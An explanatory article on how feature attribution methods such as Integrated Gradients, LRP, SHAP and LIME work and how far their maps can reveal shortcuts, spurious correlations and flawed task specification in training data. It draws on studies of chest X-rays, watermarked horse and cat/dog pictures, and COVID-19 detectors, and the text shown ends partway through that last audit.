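# Using feature attribution methods to audit dataset adequacy and task specification

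## What is a feature attribution, and what could it reveal about training data?

A feature attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, an atom, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. People mostly use these scores to explain single predictions, for example to show a radiologist which patch of tissue led a model to report cancer. Auditors also use them to look for flaws in the training data or in the definition of the task, because when a model relies on something that shouldn't matter, the cause often lies in the examples it learned from.

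Most of the models concerned are trained by supervised learning. A developer gathers examples that each pair an input with a label (the right answer), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use the example of a network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Age and existing conditions are features of the input, and the recorded outcome is the label. The developer usually sets aside a random share of the examples and measures accuracy on this held-out test set, where a model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly.

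A random split has a weakness, though: whatever oddities the training examples have, the test examples have too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe what follows. A model can pick up a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but is no part of the intended task. It then scores well on every standard test and fails in a new setting. If nearly every photograph of a cow also shows grass, "grass means cow" is a fine rule until a cow turns up on a beach. A decision rule of this kind is a shortcut. (A copyright watermark on horse photographs has served as one too.)

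In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on pictures of the same kind can't show which one the network learned.

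Shortcuts are also called Clever Hans strategies, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to its questioner's small involuntary movements, and that it got almost nothing right when it could not see them.

A shortcut can even raise the test score, so choosing a model by score alone can favor one that relies on the shortcut. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports an experiment on emotional speech in which the researchers mixed a cough into every "happy" recording and into no others. The model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

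Those researchers planted their flaw, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one that nobody had planted, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. Its scores within each hospital system were also lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two systems apart.

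The Indiana figure is based on only 39 pneumonia cases, and its confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885). A follow-up experiment by Zech and colleagues provides much stronger evidence. Its training sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

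### How the methods compute a score

Suppose an auditor has the pneumonia model but none of this background. Could the scores for a single X-ray give the problem away? A made-up model with two features shows how that might go. Let $o$ stand for lung opacity (the cloudy area that pneumonia produces on an X-ray) and $t$ for a tag that identifies the hospital, each either 0 or 1, and let the model compute

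$$F(o,t) = 0.1 + 0.2o + 0.6t + 0.1ot.$$

An X-ray with both the opacity and the tag gets $F(1,1) = 1.0$, and one with neither gets $F(0,0) = 0.1$. How much of the 0.9 difference should be attributed to each feature?

The gradient measures how steeply the output changes as a feature changes, but used as an attribution, it can give no credit to a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if $x$ were 0.

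Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an uninformative reference input such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $i$ picks out a feature and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the hospital example, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, both features equal $\alpha$ at every point on the line. The gradient for opacity is $0.2 + 0.1t = 0.2 + 0.1\alpha$, which averages 0.25 over the line, so opacity scores 0.25. The gradient for the tag is $0.6 + 0.1o = 0.6 + 0.1\alpha$, so the tag scores 0.65. The two scores add up to 0.9, the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to this change, a property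 called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral, typically with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The scores depend on the baseline, however. Suppose the baseline is instead $(0,1)$, an X-ray from the same hospital with clear lungs. The tag is then the same at both ends of the line, so it scores 0 and opacity scores 0.3. The model hasn't changed, but an auditor who had picked this baseline would have seen nothing wrong. The choice of baseline can also mislead on real images. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which Integrated Gradients with a black baseline marks the jets as unimportant. The paper also points out that completeness constrains only the total, so a large positive score and a large negative one can cancel.

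Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP; Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) divides the network's output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among its own inputs, and so on back to the pixels. In the basic rule, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron. If a neuron has relevance 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 1.35 and −0.45, and the negative share counts as evidence against the class. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints like this one and leave the exact formula open, so two people who both report using LRP may have used different rules.

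Shapley-value methods borrow from game theory, where the problem is to split a payout fairly among players who cooperated. They add the features one at a time, record how much each changes the prediction when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present. In the hospital example, opacity adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if the tag is already there, which averages to 0.25. The tag gets 0.65. The agreement with Integrated Gradients is a feature of this particular function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with everything, while the Shapley method gives each feature one half. Lundberg and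 Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods whose scores add up, only Shapley values meet three conditions they consider desirable, and they named their version SHAP. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of an input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the predictions, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. On the hospital function, LIME would return 0.25 and 0.65 if all four combinations of opacity and tag counted equally. Giving more weight to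 the combinations closer to the original moves the scores towards 0.3 and 0.7. LIME can only score the pieces it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues concede, for example, that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain why.

Occlusion is the most direct of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether the network recognised objects or just their surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left the dog's ball in view, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". In the hospital example, removing the opacity lowers the output by 0.3 and removing the tag lowers it by 0.7. These add up to 1.0, more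 than the 0.9 to be explained, because the joint term $0.1ot$ vanishes in both cases and is therefore counted twice.

An attribution map displays the scores for one input over that input, often as a heat map. Maps of the same prediction can differ a good deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey traces many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path, or what it means for a feature to be absent, and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), proves that a large class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing on some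 questions about how a model behaves. Because the proof shows only that these methods can fail, it doesn't make every map worthless, but an auditor can't assume that a map is faithful, meaning that its scores accurately describe what the model computes.

### How an auditor reasons from the scores

The audit also needs someone who knows the subject to say which features ought to matter. A radiologist would expect nearly all of the 0.9 to come from the opacity, but 72% of it comes from a tag that has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The auditor looks for mismatches like this, where the model gives too much weight to something irrelevant or too little to something relevant.

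Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and are irrelevant to either subject. They then checked the training data and found "Posting" in 22% of the messages, 99% of which were in the atheism group. On a separately collected set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After many of the unhelpful words were removed from the training messages, a retrained version did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). The word count and the web page results confirmed the problem that the attribution had suggested.

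Too little weight on relevant features is easier to overlook than too much weight on irrelevant ones, because the attributions don't highlight anything odd. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, describes how researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well as before, which means the models were using information from elsewhere in the images.

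Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can spot such cues from attribution scores, using a classifier they had deliberately trained on biased data. It told wolves from huskies, and in its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the attribution maps, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But snow is an unusually easy cue to spot because it fills a region of the picture and everyone has a word for it, neither of which is true of a faint trace of one scanner's image processing.

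Attributions can be easier to interpret for tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient ID number was strongly correlated with the label. A person reading the rows could easily overlook this, but an ID column at the top of a list of attribution scores is hard to miss. They class this as data leakage. One common form of leakage is target leakage, in which the inputs contain information that exists only because someone already knew or suspected the outcome.

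An attribution can therefore raise suspicions. To confirm one, an auditor can run an intervention test by altering the suspected feature, making a comparable control change elsewhere, and measuring the effect of each on the prediction.

### What the model uses, what the data contain and what the task should be

An attribution of 0.65 on a hospital tag is direct evidence only of what the model uses. What the data contain and what the task should be are separate questions, and each needs different evidence, so the attribution alone doesn't show that the dataset is biased.

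A model can use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues describe a dataset in which one feature is the label mixed with noise, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and a second feature, $X_2$, is the noise, which is independent of the label $Y$. The best linear model adds the two features to recover $Y$ exactly, so it gives them equal weight. A feature like $X_2$ is called a suppressor. Age can also be a suppressor. If blood pressure predicts a disease and also rises with age, a model may need age to correct the blood pressure reading, even if age is unrelated to the disease. Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all give suppressors non-zero scores.

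Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods can't be relied on to diagnose data. That seems right about the data, though the scores still have some value as a description of the function, since changing $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the output. But an auditor who took the high score as a sign that $X_2$ is correlated with the label in the data would be mistaken.

Finding out what the data contain requires examining them directly, because the attributions for $F$ would be identical whether it was learned from a training set in which the tag and pneumonia went together or someone typed in the coefficients by hand. The pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH exposed the correlation. Attribution maps also helped. When Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the hospital, its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But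 most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have removed the cue.

An attribution map can also show no trace of a flaw that the data do have. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted a patch in an image classifier's training images, then made an attribution map for a test image that the classifier got wrong. The map could not highlight the patch because the test image didn't contain it. Data attribution, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes from feature attribution, estimates how individual training examples shaped the model's behaviour.

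An auditor using Shapley values must choose whether to explain the model or the data, because computing $v(S)$ requires filling in the missing features. Suppose a model reads only the tag, and in the dataset the tag and the opacity always occur together. If a missing tag is filled in from the dataset at large, regardless of the opacity, the opacity scores zero, which is correct if the question is what the model reads. If it is filled in with the tag that usually accompanies the observed opacity, the opacity gets half the credit, because knowing it is as good as knowing the tag. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. For an auditor looking for shortcuts, filling in features independently is safer, because the other method would make this model appear to rely partly on the opacity.

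The question of what the task should be divides into dataset adequacy and task specification. Dataset adequacy is whether the data contain the examples and variation needed to learn and test the intended task. Task specification is what the inputs, labels, training objective and test together require the model to do, whatever its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues observe that their network could not have inferred from the training pictures that it was supposed to use shape. A task is underspecified when several rules fit the training and test data equally well, and someone then has to add a requirement to decide between them.

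Whether the hospital tag is a spurious feature depends on the model's task, and the score of 0.65 is the same either way. If the task is to read the film, as a radiologist does, the tag is spurious. If the task is to estimate how likely this patient is to have pneumonia, the pneumonia rate at the patient's hospital is legitimate information, at least as long as the model is used only in hospitals whose rates it has seen.

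The labels raise a similar difficulty. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, Zech and colleagues used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, and the Mount Sinai version counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. This makes "pneumonia" a proxy label, one that stands in for the quantity of interest, and its meaning differed between the hospitals. They suggest this labelling as one possible reason for the 34.2% rate at Mount Sinai. If they are right, the tag partly predicts how readily a hospital's reports are labelled positive, and a radiologist would have to decide whether a model should learn that.

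## Does a highlighted feature show what the model learned from its data?

The best-known argument for auditing data with attributions comes from a study of horse photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures for recognising 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of a picture into statistics and applies a linear rule to them. Average precision for horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

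In the LRP maps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where the picture carried a photographer's copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the dataset and found similar marks on about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the watermarks.

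Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures. When they removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction and map stayed the same. They also added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier then labelled "horse". The edits established that this classifier relied on the watermark, and the count established that the watermark appeared with horses in the data. Both conclusions hold even if the attribution map is inaccurate, although the watermark might have gone unnoticed without the map.

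They suggest that the two classifiers differed partly because of their design. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for separate areas of the picture, which makes it easy to put a lot of weight on one corner. The network had already seen zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, so it had less need of a watermark. (The Fisher vector classifier had other cues too, such as the hurdles at horse shows, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no mark.)

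Some later work has relied more heavily on the map itself. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) also reports high relevance on the watermark, for a different network trained on the same benchmark, and treats this as confirmation that the network used the shortcut. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), the maps for a model trained to flag horses as anomalies highlighted watermarks, bars, grids and fences. But watermarks are bright and have sharp edges, and many fences have sharp edges too. A map might highlight such things even if the model had not learned to associate them with horses.

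### The same watermark in three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested all of them on held-out pictures from all three. These are the average AUCs:

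| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUC is the highest in the table when the watermark is correlated with dogs and the lowest when it isn't. A rule that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded pictures and 0.5 on the balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced pictures perform about equally well on every test set.

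A useful attribution method should reflect this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five methods: Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients; Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals back through the network and drops the negative ones; and two variants of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small number to the basic rule to keep its divisions stable, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. With Clark and colleagues' settings, LRP-αβ changes the shares in the earlier LRP example from 1.35 and −0.45 to 1.8 and −0.9.

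They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute value of the attribution at pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels. $W$ is the set of $D_w = 1{,}983$ watermark pixels, and $D = 16{,}384$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means the watermark gets as much importance as an average area of the same size, and an RIW of 2 means it gets twice as much. The maximum, about 8.3, occurs when all the importance falls on the watermark.

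If attributions showed what a network had learned about cats and dogs, the RIW would be high for the confounded networks and close to 1 for the others. The next table gives the average RIW for cat pictures with the watermark added. Its last two columns give $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW accounted for by whether the test picture has the watermark (across all three kinds of network) and, separately, by whether the watermark was linked to the class in training (across the confounded and balanced networks).

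| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | $R^2$, watermark in picture | $R^2$, link to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

All five methods highlight the watermark for all three kinds of network. For the same pictures without the watermark, the RIW is close to 1. In the Integrated Gradients maps of a balanced network, the watermark covers 12% of the picture but receives about 21% of the importance. An auditor who saw only those maps might well report a shortcut that didn't exist. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training have the highest scores. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture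 to picture.

Clark and colleagues also ran an edge-detection filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no model. The filter's RIW on the watermarked cats was 1.79, slightly above the highest score from any of the five attribution methods on the balanced networks (1.77). They conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the test picture, and only to a minor extent what the network learned.

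The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. Training did matter, since the watermark received noticeably more importance in networks trained without watermarks. The difference between these and the balanced networks accounts for up to 33% of the variation. The paper acknowledges that unfamiliarity contributes. But the result that matters most to an auditor holds up well. A high score on the watermark barely distinguished networks that used it as a shortcut from networks for which it was irrelevant.

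### Why bright pixels score highly

Part of the explanation is that Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, that distance is the pixel's brightness. Suppose two pixels each have an average gradient of 0.5, and their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.05, although the network is equally sensitive to both.

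Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The images contained the same information, and the new networks had almost the same AUCs. But under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, even for networks that relied on the watermark. The same happened under Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Under Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the area's importance. So a method can also miss a real shortcut because of how the images encode colour.

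A companion experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.968 on test pictures with the same confound, but 0.643 when brightness was unrelated to the class. Darkness predicted the class as well as brightness did, but every attribution method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel less importance in darkened pictures and more in brightened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

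### Suppressors

There is also a legitimate reason for a network to give weight to an uninformative watermark. It may need to subtract the watermark to see what lies underneath, which would make the watermark a suppressor, like age in the blood pressure example. In the simplest case, an input has two features,

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $n$ is noise that is independent of it. The best rule is $x_1 - x_2$. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, its weights of 1 and −1 make the two features look equally important, although $x_2$ is independent of $y$.

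A suppressor's score can be larger in magnitude than the prediction. If $y = 1$ and $n = 5$, then $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 5$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives $x_1$ a score of 6 and the suppressor $x_2$ a score of −5, although the prediction is only 1. The weights also depend on the units. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the general case, in which $x_1 = a_1 y + d_1 n$ and $x_2 = d_2 n$, and the best weight for $x_2$ is $-d_1/(a_1 d_2)$. If $a_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ records the noise at a tenth of its strength in $x_1$, the weight is −10.

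An auditor who deleted $x_2$ as a spurious feature would make the model's predictions worse, because $x_1$ alone accounts for only half of the variation in $y$ if $y$ and $n$ vary equally. An intervention test wouldn't warn the auditor, since it would correctly show that the model uses $x_2$ but not why.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes to call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that definition, a watermark that goes with horses can be important and a suppressor can't. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in photographs. In the two-feature example, the correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ would expose the suppressor without any attribution. (A simple correlation can overlook features that are informative only in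 combination, so a low value doesn't settle the matter in general.)

However, suppression doesn't seem to explain the cats and dogs result. If the balanced networks highlighted the watermark because they had learned to subtract it, their RIW should have been higher than that of networks trained on images without watermarks, but it was lower under every method.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

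The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) concern only the model, not the data. They apply to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three possible models:

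- The output rises from 0 to 0.6 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays flat from there on.
- The output stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, then climbs through 0.6 at $x = 1$ and keeps climbing.
- The output rises to 0.9 at $x = 0.5$, then falls through 0.6 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling.

The score is 0.6 in every case because completeness requires it to equal the change in output between the baseline and the input. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 leaves the flat model's output unchanged, raises the climbing model's output and lowers the falling model's output. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

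Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. The result assumes that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions and that the baseline gives some weight to points outside the neighbourhood of the input. No test based on the score alone can therefore be reliable for all such models. In the worst case, its true positive and true negative rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

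This is a worst-case result, so it can't establish that the networks people actually train resemble the counterexamples. It also has exceptions. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. To test trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could identify the features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

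Their image test changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, though, and removing a whole watermark is a much larger change. Completeness helps measure the effect of that larger change. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients is the same picture without the watermark, every other pixel is already at its baseline value and scores zero. The scores on the watermark therefore add up to exactly the change in output that the watermark causes. However, the auditor could get the same number by running the model on both pictures and subtracting one output from the other.

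Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying, but it takes many model runs if the auditor wants a guarantee. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of the size they specify more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### What the randomisation checks prove

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map changes when the model does. They took Inception v3, a large image classifier, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down in 17 steps. A map meant to show what the network learned should change drastically. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a relative of Deconvolution, hardly changed. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which scores coarse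 regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomization, the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the bird also remains visible in LRP maps of another network.

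In their other check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network can't have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like, because the labels had no connection with the pictures. Its Integrated Gradients map of a 0 still showed the digit, although many of the attributions had changed sign. The researchers warn that an analyst who looked only at the map could mistake it for a sensible explanation.

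A method that fails these checks can't help find flaws in a model or its data, because its output would be much the same for a different model. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. An outline that remains after the weights are randomised may also be correct, because Adebayo and colleagues show that even a single convolutional layer with random weights responds differently at edges. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights.

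The checks also help explain the later watermark results. For common networks without additive constants, LRP-ε gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the product.

### Replies to the watermark experiment

No published reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared yet, but their own figures are enough to test the more obvious objections.

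One objection is that the maps may be faithful to the networks even if they are uninformative about the data. This is quite plausible for the networks trained without watermarks. The three test sets contain the same underlying animals, so a network that ignored watermarks would have the same AUC on all of them, but the AUC falls from 0.898 to 0.871 and 0.847. The unfamiliar watermark evidently affects the output, so a faithful map should give it some importance. The objection is less convincing for the balanced networks, whose AUC stays between 0.886 and 0.892 while the RIW under Integrated Gradients is 1.72. Even there, individual predictions might shift without much effect on the AUC. Settling the question would require measuring how far adding the watermark moves each prediction and comparing that shift with that prediction's RIW.

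An audit of the data, though, needs attributions that are accurate about the data, not only about the model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found a growing trend in business research of using attributions to draw conclusions about data. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, show how inaccurate such conclusions can be for tabular data. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features from a known linear formula, fitted four kinds of model, and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true ranking. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.20, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 runs it was negative.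 Because the comparison is with the formula behind the data, some of the disagreement may come from models that learned a different rule, which the methods might have described accurately. Either way, the rankings would mislead an auditor about the data.

Another objection is that the RIW uses absolute values, so it ignores whether scores cancel out. Suppose four watermark pixels have scores of 0.3, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2. Their absolute values add up to 1, but their net contribution is zero. If all four scores were positive, the absolute total would be the same, but the net contribution would be 1. A watermark should push a confounded network towards "dog", but there is no reason to expect it to push a balanced network either way, so signed totals might separate the two networks where the RIW doesn't. The randomisation checks make this more credible, because signs changed while absolute scores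 stayed similar. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, so the objection remains open. Signed totals would not help an auditor who looks only at which areas are highlighted.

The most promising reply is to compare the network with a control. The $R^2$ of 0.02 or 0.03 for the link to the class understates how useful this could be, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark's presence accounts for most of the variation. For watermarked pictures of cats, the average RIW under LRP-αβ is 2.11 for the confounded networks and 1.77 for the balanced ones. Based on the published standard errors, that gap is about one standard deviation of the scores for individual pictures, and the gap for Integrated Gradients is about 0.7 standard deviations. These scores are averages over five networks, so an auditor with a single network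 would see more noise, but comparing the same pictures under both networks would remove some of it.

The result depends on the choice of control. Compared with a network that has never seen a watermark, which has an RIW of 3.18 under LRP-αβ, the confounded network appears to rely on the watermark less than it should. Only a comparison with the balanced control shows a difference in the right direction, and to build that control, the auditor must already suspect the watermark and be able to add or remove it. That auditor can edit the test pictures and watch the predictions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the car, without training a second network.

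## How can an auditor prove that a highlighted feature drives predictions?

The most direct proof is an intervention test, in which the auditor edits the feature and runs the model again. A control edit is equally important, because a network may react to almost any change. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built such controls into an audit of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Developers had mostly published directions for building their detectors, not the trained networks. The team therefore built a representative network and then hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

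### Positives from one source, negatives from another

The audit used two datasets. One, the pooled dataset, was built the same way as the data behind many published detectors. It included 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the NIH, none of whom had COVID-19. Its other 408 X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images from journal figures and websites, and 312 of them were positive for COVID-19.

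In the Valencia dataset, the 96,270 negative X-rays came from a single hospital (the PadChest collection), while the 1,596 positive X-rays came from several hospitals (BIMCV-COVID-19+). Despite this difference, the dataset looked fairer because all its images came from one region of Spain and one research team published them.

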